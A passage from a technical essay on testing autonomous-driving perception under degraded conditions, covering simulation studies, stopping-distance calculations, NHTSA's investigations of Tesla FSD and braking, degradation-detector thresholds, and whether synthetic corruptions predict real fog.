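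None of these experiments degraded the camera images, so they establish a method for testing degradation but don't show its effects. Fog could impair the monitors, since they depend on the planner's own perception. In one simulated run, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, and the simpler monitor predicted no crash.

### Degrading the input of a whole driving system

A University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, tests UniAD and a second camera-based planner, ST-P3, under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor light, image distortions and sensor failures. Its framework has three activities. The first creates the degraded data, runs the planners and calculates Total Risk, which combines how soon an incident would happen, how close the car would come and how severe the impact would be. The second trains a separate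 model to predict, from the planner's intermediate outputs, how far Total Risk will rise above its normal level. The third runs that model during driving so the car can react.

Total Risk distinguishes near misses from crashes and slow crashes from fast ones, which a collision count can't do. But the first part starts from an augmented dataset, so the incidents appear to come from planned paths rather than from a car whose braking changes the next image.

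The most useful result for testers is that when a camera failed, UniAD stopped detecting anything, while ST-P3 detected objects that weren't there. The same fault could therefore make one car drive into an obstacle and the other brake for no reason, so testing one planner would be little help in predicting how the other behaves. The predictors also generalised from severe conditions to milder ones, but failed badly when trained on mild conditions and used in severe ones.

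Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology connected detection to stopping distance more directly in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five general-purpose detectors processed its camera images. The researchers calculated the stopping distance as

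$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), this gives about 26 metres. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and to stay there. The spread of the five confidences measured how much the detectors disagreed.

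They ran 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects blocking the sign, then 1,056 more with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. The table shows some of the failures they describe.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---:|---|
| Clear day, ambulance hiding part of the sign | about 0 | 13.6 m |
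| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Dense fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree in front | 0.70 | 19.6 m, then unstable until about 8 m |

Detection at 13.6 metres is too late. The car travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction, so it would start braking at the sign and stop about 12 metres beyond it. But most of that delay came from the ambulance blocking the sign, since adding rain or darkness delayed detection by only another metre or two. A blocked sign makes the scene difficult without degrading the sensor data. One detector, YOLOv8, gave clearer evidence on degradation, because it became less confident as the fog thickened even when nothing blocked the sign.

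The test is also too lenient in rain. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car on wet asphalt (f = 0.25) needs 51 metres to stop, but they kept the limit at 25.55 metres in every simulated scenario. Averaging the detectors' confidence scores makes the test stricter. If four detectors each report 0.9 and the fifth detects nothing, the average is 0.72 and the sign counts as missed.

Disagreement between detectors was often high where the car needed to decide, but the detectors could also agree when all of them were wrong. The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres, so they agreed perfectly. At 10 mph, their average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, then recovered.

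In the simulation, the car held 30 mph regardless of the detectors' output. It never braked, so the tests were not closed-loop. They used the physics of stopping to determine which detections came too late. This requires less computation than simulating the whole drive, but it can't show how an early, uncertain detection might have slowed the car.

### Errors in the sensor data or in the list of objects

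A tester can inject errors into the sensor data, where real faults begin, or into the perception model's output before it reaches the planner. That output is a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

Injecting errors into the sensor data shows how much each later stage reduces their effect. Toschi, Sanic and colleagues did this with version 3.5 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in *Characterizing Perception Module Performance and Robustness in Production-Scale Autonomous Driving System*. They brightened camera images or raised their contrast, and they deleted 25% or 50% of the lidar points or shifted the points, typically by 10 centimetres. Apollo's final fusion stage combines the objects detected by the camera and the lidar, and its output deteriorated less than that of the noisy sensor.

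Lidar noise affected the combined output more than camera noise did, which Toschi and colleagues attribute to the camera's narrower view. Their comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two sensors, because they made the noisy sensor the main one each time, and Apollo uses the main sensor to decide when to combine the data. They also measured accuracy against Apollo's own output on clean data, so the score didn't fall if Apollo missed a pedestrian in both the clean and noisy versions. The scenes came from recordings, so no car reacted to the errors.

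Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue for the other method in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*. They argue that rendering realistic data takes a lot of resources and that all of a car's sensors have to show the same scene consistently. With their method, a test engineer can sketch a map and some moving boxes in minutes, and software adds the mistakes a perception system would make.

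Wong and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of simulated mistakes matters. They ran a planner on the output of a real lidar perception system and noted the scenarios in which its planned path led to a collision. Then they replaced that output with simulated versions and checked whether the same scenarios still produced collisions. The table gives the results per 100 original collisions. The last column follows from two figures they published, the share of original collisions reproduced and the overlap between the two sets of collisions.

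| Simulated perception errors | Collisions reproduced | Extra collisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (perfect perception) | 58 | 10 |
| Random noise and random misses | 93 | 169 |
| Learned from each object's size and movement | 64 | 10 |
| Learned from the whole scene | 74 | 14 |

A simulation with perfect perception missed 42% of the collisions. Random noise reproduced nearly all of them but also produced far more collisions than the real perception errors caused, so it didn't reliably show which scenarios were dangerous. The best version used a neural network that had learned where the real system tends to fail, for example when one vehicle hides another.

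That network was trained on the ordinary output of one perception system, so it can't predict the mistakes that system makes when fog degrades its sensors. An engineer would first have to run the system on real or simulated fog and record its errors. Injecting errors into the output instead tests, for example, how late a detection can come before the car crashes. It would be sensible to combine the two methods by collecting errors from corrupted recordings and then testing their consequences in a simulation that takes little compute. The simulated errors would have to last as long as the recorded ones, because noise that changes at every step gives the car repeated chances to recover.

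Output errors are hard to inject into some systems. UniAD's planner uses internal signals as well as detected objects, so altering only the object list would leave some of the original information in place. The collision-risk models that score dashcam video directly have no object list, so the tester has to degrade the images.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict collisions?

If accuracy on corrupted data predicted collisions well, benchmark tests, which take fewer resources, would be enough. In principle, though, two detectors with the same accuracy can cause very different numbers of crashes. Suppose each finds 90% of the cars in a set of frames. One misses every car in a random tenth of the frames, so the chance that it misses a given car in five consecutive frames is 1 in 100,000. The other misses the same tenth of the cars in every frame. A vehicle using the first detector almost always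 brakes in time, while one using the second hits one in ten of the stationary cars in its path.

Evidence from Apollo suggests that many detection errors are harmless. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) repeatedly added, removed, moved or turned pedestrians, vehicles and animals in a simulator to find scenes that Apollo 7.0 handles badly. They did not degrade the sensors. In half of the 300 runs where they measured missed obstacles with camera and lidar combined, Apollo missed at least 40% of them. Yet they found only 11 bad outcomes, including eight collisions, in 1,200 runs.

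That is not a collision rate, because most runs lasted five seconds and the researchers continued only selected ones for up to 45. The individual cases are more informative. In one, Apollo detected a pedestrian in 45% of frames over four seconds, then in every frame for about the last half second before hitting them. It detected the pedestrian in about half the frames overall, but the steady detections came too late to prevent the collision. In another, Apollo hit a deer that it had never detected. When Pham and colleagues replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, there was no crash.

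Better detection wouldn't prevent every collision. In Xiong and colleagues' recorded drives, 71% to 85% of the colliding plans involved an object that the planner had detected. The planner had misjudged where the object would go, or had planned a path into it anyway. This weakens the link between detection accuracy and collisions, but less than it seems to, because an object counted as detected even if its estimated position was up to two metres off, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The sensors were also clean, and heavy fog would probably increase the share of collisions with undetected objects.

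Other results support the benchmarks. Wong and colleagues used average precision to measure how closely each simulated perception output matched the real one. The versions that matched best also reproduced the planner's collisions best, except that the order of the two worst was reversed. In the NeuroNCAP tests, the monitor with the highest AUROC (87%) also had the lowest average collision rate. But the hand-written rule had a slightly higher AUROC than the simpler monitor (80% against 78%) and a higher collision rate (33% against 27%). This reversal is weak evidence because the gap in AUROC was well within the statistical uncertainty.

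Engineers could settle the question for a particular car with a direct experiment. They would connect perhaps ten detectors to the same planner with the same thresholds, and apply the same corruptions to each. They would measure accuracy on recorded frames and collisions in the simulator, then check whether the two tests rank the detectors the same way. They should also check whether a more specific measure, such as the distance at which a detector reliably finds objects in the car's path, predicts collisions better than average precision does.

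The experiment would need a second planner, because a cautious one that keeps long gaps can tolerate errors that make another crash. It would also need corruptions that the engineers hadn't used when choosing the accuracy measure. If that measure still predicted collisions, a manufacturer could use it to screen new versions and simulate only the most promising ones. I expect it to predict collisions fairly well for faults that blind a detector completely, but poorly for brief or partial faults, where timing decides the outcome.

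### Rendering errors, few scenarios and needless stops

Critics of closed-loop tests point out that a simulator adds degradation of its own. UniAD was trained on real nuScenes images but drove on rendered ones in NeuroNCAP, so some of its collisions may be due to the rendering. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's images aren't photorealistic, that its weather is simplified and that its camera images stay sharp at speeds where real ones would blur.

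Supporters can reply that the difference between conditions matters more than the absolute collision rate. If the same car crashes in 10% of clear runs and 30% of foggy ones, the rendering alone can't explain the increase, because it was the same in both. This argument holds as long as the rendering and the fog don't make each other's effects worse. A detector that already performs poorly on artificial-looking cars may fail in simulated fog even if it would have worked in similar fog on a real road.

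The small number of scenarios is a harder objection to answer. NeuroNCAP's 1,000 official runs come from 20 scenarios based on 14 recorded scenes, and one of those scenes appears in all three scenario types. The simulator's creators had reported a collision rate of 68.7% for UniAD, while Xiong and colleagues found a rate of 63.9% for the same version under the same official settings. A fault that changed the rate by five points would therefore be hard to distinguish from the variation between two sets of runs.

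The number of combinations to simulate multiplies with each added setting. Vassilev and colleagues had 972 combinations from five weather settings with three values each and four levels of obstruction, and a sixth weather setting would have tripled that. A guided search like Pham and colleagues' finds failures faster, but the result depends on what guides it. When they searched for scenes that activated new parts of Apollo's neural networks, most of the obstacles ended up to the left of the car, whereas a search for undetected obstacles scattered them all around it. Neither set shows how often a failure would occur in traffic, so a tester who wants a rate still needs randomly chosen scenarios.

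The most serious objection is that a car can avoid collisions by stopping all the time. Every NeuroNCAP scenario contains a hazard, so the collision rate doesn't penalize needless stops. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their braking rule is ready for the road. Their comparison doesn't include a car that simply brakes at the first step. Such a baseline would have shown how much of the improvement came from predicting danger and how much from braking early and often.

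Degradation makes the problem worse, because a fault that raises every risk score could reduce collisions in closed-loop simulation, just as it can improve recall on accident clips. Testers can guard against this by running each scenario twice with the same fog, once with the hazard and once without it. Every stop in the run without the hazard is needless, so they can count those stops alongside the collisions in the other run.

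Even then, the two counts don't show how a car should drive in very poor visibility. Slowing from 37 to 20 mph in thick fog may be the right response if the car has detected that its camera is no longer reliable, even though it would look like a fault in a test that rewards steady progress.

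## When the system must notice its own degradation

A car that slows from 37 to 20 mph in thick fog needs a way to detect that its camera has become unreliable. A degradation detector checks whether the sensor data are still good enough and, if they aren't, warns the driver or triggers a fallback such as a lower speed.

Supporters of testing the degradation detector point out that no perception model works in all conditions. Engineers design each system for certain roads, weather, light and speeds, and sooner or later fog or glare will take the car outside these operating conditions. The test should therefore measure how soon the detector detects the problem and whether the response comes in time. A system that finds no cars in dense fog could pass if it hands over to the driver early enough, while one that loses only a little accuracy could fail if it gives the driver no warning.

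### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

NHTSA is investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. It opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. At that point, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the alleged problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

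On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles and narrowed the allegation. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the allegation is now that FSD's degradation detector fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Reuters reported that an engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA has not found that a defect exists.

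Tesla introduced the detector in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. On 28 November 2023, a car using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla filed its report of that crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The agency has linked nine crashes to the alleged defect, including the fatal one, and is examining six more. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

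Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not necessarily mean it would have prevented those three, and it apparently would not have changed the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one.

Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these cases, because the agency learned of them through crashes and the number of times the detector worked in fog or glare is unknown. There may also have been more crashes, because Tesla said limits in its data kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant ones.

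Tesla says that drivers using FSD must pay attention and intervene when necessary. According to the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera system.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". Even when the driver is responsible, the system needs a good degradation detector, because a driver who expects it to cope with fog has little reason to take over until an alert sounds.

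### What NHTSA wants to measure

The information request, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, covers much of what a tester would need to judge a degradation detector. In one item, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility after the obscurity first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged. The item also covers the time from detection to the driver's alert, the time from the alert to disengagement, and the conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

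NHTSA wants to know the maximum detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the accuracy of relative speed measurements. An engineer could use these figures to work out whether an alert leaves enough distance to stop.

For each of the two detector versions named in the letter, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, Tesla must supply the cut-off and the counts of correct detections, missed detections, false detections and correct all-clears. It must also state how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust its training and test data contain, and whether it adjusted the cut-offs because of photon counting. The last question matters because a change in image processing can shift the detector's scores, making a cut-off chosen for the old images unsuitable for the new ones.

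A timely alert can still fail if the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers' ability to respond. It also asks what confidence value triggers each alert and whether the driver can dismiss it.

Another request covers updates released since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility. Tesla must describe any trade-offs, such as more missed detections.

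Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about alert thresholds and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the requests about delays and the detector's error counts.

Outsiders may never see these figures. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own systems. Another response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The investigation was still under way when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported on a crash of 13 October 2026.

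### How early an alert must come

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) towards a stationary one. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the distance needed to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 45 + 64 = 109 \text{ metres}$$

The car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds at its original speed, so an alert any later than that leads to a collision.

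| Alert before impact at original speed | Distance left | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1.0 s | 30 m | Hits at 67 mph |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | Hits at 59 mph |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | Hits at 49 mph |
| 3.0 s | 90 m | Hits at 37 mph |
| 3.5 s | 105 m | Hits at 17 mph |
| 3.7 s | 111 m | Stops 2 m short |

With one second's notice, the car hits the obstacle before the driver touches the brake. Even a system that braked instantly would hit it at 49 mph. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is also short for a driver who has been looking away. If the reaction takes three seconds, the stopping distance rises to 154 metres.

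Any delay in the detector uses up the same distance. If the car enters a fog bank 150 metres before a hidden stationary car and the detector takes two seconds to raise the alert, the car has 90 metres left by then and hits the obstacle at 37 mph.

A degradation detector has an advantage over a collision alarm because it doesn't need to find the obstacle. Fog is visible as soon as the car enters it, and often before. Testers should therefore measure the detector's delay from when the degradation begins. If they measure from when the obstacle appears, a detector gets no credit for flagging the fog ten seconds earlier, and one that responds only after the image has failed completely can seem fast.

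### The detector makes its own errors

A degradation detector has a cut-off and produces both misses and false alarms, just like the system it monitors. Suppose the cameras are too degraded for safe use in 1% of driving minutes, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 1,000 hours of driving, it would correctly flag 570 minutes and wrongly flag 1,188, so about two in three of its alerts would be false.

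At a little over one false alert an hour, many drivers would start to ignore the alerts. The manufacturer could raise the cut-off or make the alert less intrusive, but either change would make a real warning easier to miss. Improving the detector would avoid this problem.

The detector and the perception model can also fail together. Suppose the perception model misses a stationary car in 20% of foggy scenes and the detector misses the fog in 10%. If the errors are independent, both fail in 2% of scenes. If the detector tends to miss the same fog that hides the car, both can fail in as many as 10%. Such joint failures are especially likely when the detector uses the same camera images as the perception model. The crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead and gave no timely alert are consistent with this, although NHTSA hasn't established why the two failures coincided.

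A second type of sensor, such as radar, would provide more independent evidence. But a disagreement between radar and camera doesn't show which is wrong, so the system still needs a rule for what to do next.

Researchers have tried to make a system's response to its own degradation proportionate to the danger. ReSonAte, a framework from 2021, uses bow-tie diagrams, which show how a threat can lead to an accident and which safeguards could prevent it. It estimates each safeguard's chance of failure from current conditions and monitor outputs, and recalculates the risk as the vehicle moves. Antonante and colleagues' 2023 task-aware estimator relates a perception failure to the car's planned path, so missing a parked car behind a wall matters little, while missing one in the lane ahead can trigger a safety manoeuvre. Neither method can respond to a fault that no monitor reports.

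### Lowering or learning the threshold

If fog lowers every collision-risk score, lowering the decision threshold can compensate, but only when the detector has correctly identified the kind of fault. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold from 1 to 0 fully made up for such a shift.

| Condition | Recall, threshold 1 | False-alarm rate, threshold 1 | Recall, threshold 0 | False-alarm rate, threshold 0 |
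|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear weather | 84% | 16% | 98% | 50% |
| Fault lowers all scores by 1 | 50% | 2% | 84% | 16% |
| Fault halves the gap between the means | 50% | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| Fault raises all scores by 1 | 98% | 50% | 99.9% | 84% |

In the third row, the lower threshold recovers the lost recall but triggers an alarm in half of all harmless moments. In the last row, it makes an already intolerable system worse. That case is realistic, since Guan and colleagues' model raised its score when half the image was missing. Knowing that the camera is degraded is therefore not enough to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

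Even a correct rule for fog can do harm if the detector often sees fog where there is none. Let p be the share of driving that is foggy, r the share of foggy driving that the detector recognises, and f the share of clear driving that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,G > (1-p)\,f\,L$$

where G is the harm avoided by the lower threshold in fog and L the harm it adds in clear weather. With the earlier costs, in which a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, G and L are equal in this example. They then cancel out, and if r is 90% and f is 2%, the rule pays off only where more than about 2.2% of driving is foggy. In a drier region the same software would do more harm than good.

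A model can also learn its threshold during training, as Guan and colleagues' dual-branch model did, so engineers do not have to choose one by hand. But a learned threshold depends on the training data, and if those data come mostly from clear conditions, it can work as badly in the dark as a hand-picked one. In Guan and colleagues' clip of a distant night-time collision, the score never reached the learned threshold. A model could learn a separate threshold for each condition, but it would need labelled dangerous moments from every condition and a reliable way to tell the conditions apart.

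### Slowing down

A car that slows down needs less warning, whatever the fault has done to its risk scores. The system mainly has to know how far away it can reliably detect a stationary car. If that distance is R, the highest speed from which the driver can still stop is

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aR} - at$$

The table uses the same reaction time of 1.5 seconds and decelerations of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one.

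| Reliable detection distance | Highest speed, dry | Highest speed, wet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 109 m | 67 mph | 54 mph |
| 75 m | 53 mph | 43 mph |
| 50 m | 40 mph | 33 mph |
| 30 m | 28 mph | 24 mph |

Jiang and colleagues' perception characteristics distance could serve as R if engineers measured it for the car's own detector in each condition. A tester could then compare the car's speed in fog with the highest speed from which it could stop within R. This is a stricter test than checking whether an alert came on, because a car can show a warning and continue at 67 mph.

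Slowing down can also cause problems. A driver behind may not expect a car to brake on an open motorway, and a detector whose score hovers around its cut-off could make the car slow down and speed up repeatedly. Engineers can reduce this switching by using two cut-offs, for example slowing the car when the degradation score rises above 0.7 and returning to normal only when it falls below 0.4. However, the gap between the cut-offs also keeps the car slow for longer after each false detection.

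### Abstaining when the prediction is uncertain

A system can also abstain, which means that it gives no answer for some inputs and passes the decision to a fallback. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a guarantee to a model's answers, and a dual-threshold version uses it to decide when to abstain. For a model that labels the lane ahead as "vehicle" or "empty road", the method has five steps:

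1. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that they didn't use in training.
2. For each one, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. They sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. This value, q, is the first threshold.
4. For a new image, the model returns every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. The result may contain one label, both or neither.
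5. A second threshold determines whether the answer is certain enough to use. Engineers can choose it from a ROC curve that shows how well the model's uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones.

With 999 examples and an α of 10%, q is the 900th smallest score. Suppose q is 0.7. The model then returns every label with a probability of at least 0.3, and the system abstains when the higher of the two probabilities is below 0.7. The next table shows what could happen as fog thickens around the same stationary car.

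| Image | Probability of vehicle | Probability of empty road | Labels returned | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.10 | Vehicle | Correct answer |
| Light fog | 0.55 | 0.45 | Both | Abstains |
| Dense fog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Empty road | Wrong answer |

In light fog, the model assigns similar probabilities to the labels, so its confidence falls below the abstention threshold and the system switches to a safer fallback, as intended. In dense fog, the model assigns high confidence to the wrong label, so the threshold doesn't trigger the fallback.

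The returned labels are guaranteed to include the true one at least 90% of the time, however poor the model, if the new images and the labelled examples are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that nobody could tell from the data which images came from the calibration set and which from the road. This assumption fails when the calibration images are clear and the road images are foggy.

Coverage can fall sharply. Suppose the error scores, on a suitable scale, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold covers 90% of them. If fog raises every score by 1, coverage falls to 61%, and if it raises them by 2, to 24%. The method would not detect the change, because the system doesn't have the true labels on the road.

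In dense fog, a collision model's output might drift to the share of training examples that show danger, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest. If that share were 8%, the output would be 0.08, and the model would appear 92% certain that the road was safe. An abstention rule based only on the model's confidence would accept that prediction, even though the fog had made it unreliable.

Engineers can add foggy images to the calibration set, which restores the coverage guarantee for that mixture of weather but not for fog alone. If a fifth of the images are foggy, coverage of 98% in clear weather and 58% in fog still averages 90%. They can also calibrate separately for each condition, but then the car must identify the condition correctly to apply the right threshold.

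Testers should report how often the system abstains and what the car does each time, as well as the error rate on the predictions the system does make. The error rate alone is not enough, because a system that always abstains makes no wrong predictions. A car travelling at 30 metres a second keeps moving when the system abstains. If there is an obstacle ahead, an automatic brake that abstains without a fallback has the same effect as one that fails to detect the obstacle.

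### The case for leaving the threshold fixed

These alternatives all make the car's behavior depend on a second judgement. With a fixed threshold, the same risk score always produces the same decision. Engineers can choose the value, test it and keep it until the next software version. When something goes wrong, investigators don't have to work out which of several thresholds was active.

Fixing the threshold greatly reduces the number of tests. A manufacturer that wants to cover 20 types and levels of degradation needs 20 sets of tests with a fixed threshold, but 100 if the system can choose among five thresholds. The manufacturer can't skip the combinations in which the threshold doesn't suit the degradation, because the system will sometimes select the wrong threshold. It also has to test the moments when the threshold changes, because a car driving in and out of mist could switch thresholds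 just as a hazard appears.

This is a strong argument against adjusting an emergency brake on the basis of a poorly tested detector. It is a weaker argument for a fixed threshold than it seems, because the share of dangers the brake catches can fall sharply in fog even if the threshold stays the same. A manufacturer that verified the threshold only in clear weather would know very little about how the brake behaves in fog.

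Engineers can keep most of the benefits of both by fixing the emergency-braking threshold and letting the detector control speed, following distance and driver alerts. A false detection would then usually delay and annoy the driver rather than cause an emergency stop. If the detector missed a real degradation, emergency braking would work as it does now. The detector could still make driving worse if it slowed the car too often or too sharply, and Tesla's history provides some evidence of how much harm that does.

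### What needless braking costs

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that slowed down for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints and covered about 416,000 vehicles. The investigation grew to 695,000 vehicles, and the agency closed it without requiring any action. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency announced the closure on 2 July.

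By then the agency had counted about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records, and had found no collisions. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. They usually overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

A simple calculation helps explain why so many incidents led to no identified crash. Suppose a driver follows at 30 metres a second with a gap of 45 metres. The car ahead slows by 15 mph, and the follower brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by about 10 metres. If the car ahead makes a full emergency stop, the same delay uses up all 45 metres, and a driver following any closer would hit it. The Tesla record therefore supports the view that a moderate, needless slowdown does limited harm. It can't justify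 a lower threshold for emergency braking, which NHTSA treated as a separate system and did not investigate here.

The case also suggests that a fog detector would not solve the problem, because many of the complaints came from sunny days with shadows on the road, when there was no fog or dust to detect. Some patterns in Tesla's data matched its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected slowing, and reports to the agency eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints tended to follow publicity, so their decline is only a rough measure of the fall in false braking. NHTSA added that closing the case does not mean that no defect exists.

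These figures and the FSD investigation together favour accepting some extra slowdowns in poor visibility. The braking investigation found thousands of incidents and no crashes, while the visibility investigation has nine crashes, one of them fatal. The two can't be compared as rates, because they cover different vehicles, periods and ways of reporting. But they show why a manufacturer might tune its system the wrong way, since drivers complain about needless braking but rarely about fog that the detector missed. An update that reduces braking complaints therefore needs a test of how many degraded scenes the system now misses.

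## Does simulated degradation predict real degradation?

A manufacturer needs thousands of degraded scenes to count how many times its system misses a hazard in them, but few recordings show a hazard in real fog. Software will have to produce most of the scenes, so the count is useful only if simulated fog affects the system much as real fog does.

Researchers disagree about whether simulated degradation predicts real degradation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) calls synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy for real conditions and concludes that photographing real bad weather is unnecessary. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset with three densities of fog, advises users to check any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

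The answer depends partly on what the test is for. An engineer choosing between two detectors only needs the simulation to rank them correctly. Predicting a car's loss of accuracy in fog requires a simulated loss of the right size. Setting a braking threshold requires the right miss rate at that threshold, which a simulation can get badly wrong even when it ranks the detectors correctly.

### Gaussian noise and fog

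Liu and colleagues tested their accident predictor, ROAR, using Gaussian noise to represent fog and heavy rain. They did not compare the noise with recordings of real bad weather, but we can partly check it against the physics of fog.

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light that the droplets scatter towards the camera. If an object at distance d has a true brightness J, the camera records

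$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where A is the brightness of the fog itself and β measures its density. Distant objects fade towards the colour of the fog. The brightness difference between a car and the road behind it shrinks by the factor exp(−βd), if both are about equally far away. The table uses β = 0.03 per metre, a visibility of about 100 metres, and a dark car that differs from the road by 100 of a camera's 255 brightness levels in clear air.

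| Distance | Contrast left | Difference between car and road |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 m | 55% | 55 levels |
| 40 m | 30% | 30 levels |
| 80 m | 9% | 9 levels |
| 109 m | 4% | 4 levels |

A car travelling at 67 mph needs about 109 metres to stop, so it must detect hazards from at least that far away, and fog hides distant objects first.

Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the car would still differ from the road by 100 levels on average, even though the picture would look terrible. Because the errors are independent, averaging over 100 pixels reduces the typical error to 5 levels, and including the next frame reduces it further, since its errors are new. Noise does affect distant cars more, because they cover fewer pixels, but fog also reduces their contrast, and the fog is still there in the next frame.

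Fog also affects lidar in a way that camera noise cannot reproduce. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) added a physical model of fog to the CARLA simulator and ran a lidar detector in it. As the fog thickened, the detection range shrank, and in the densest fog the detector reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians close to the car. The same fog could therefore hide a real hazard and trigger needless braking, since a false object at close range can have a very short time to collision.

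Heavy rain doesn't resemble Gaussian noise either. Drops on a windscreen blur whole patches of the picture until the wiper removes them. ROAR's noise test is a reasonable check of how the model handles electronic noise, like the noise a camera produces in the dark, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles fog or rain.

### Do simulated corruptions rank models correctly?

A simulation that looks unrealistic could still rank models in the same order as real degradation would. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or person. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and size for that dataset.

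Agnihotri and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to Cityscapes images at severity 3 of 5. They then ran the same models on ACDC, which contains real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, and correlated the two sets of scores.

A correlation r is easier to interpret as the chance that two randomly chosen models come out in the same order on both tests. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, that chance is

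$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The last column of the table uses this formula. Guessing would give 50%.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 59% |

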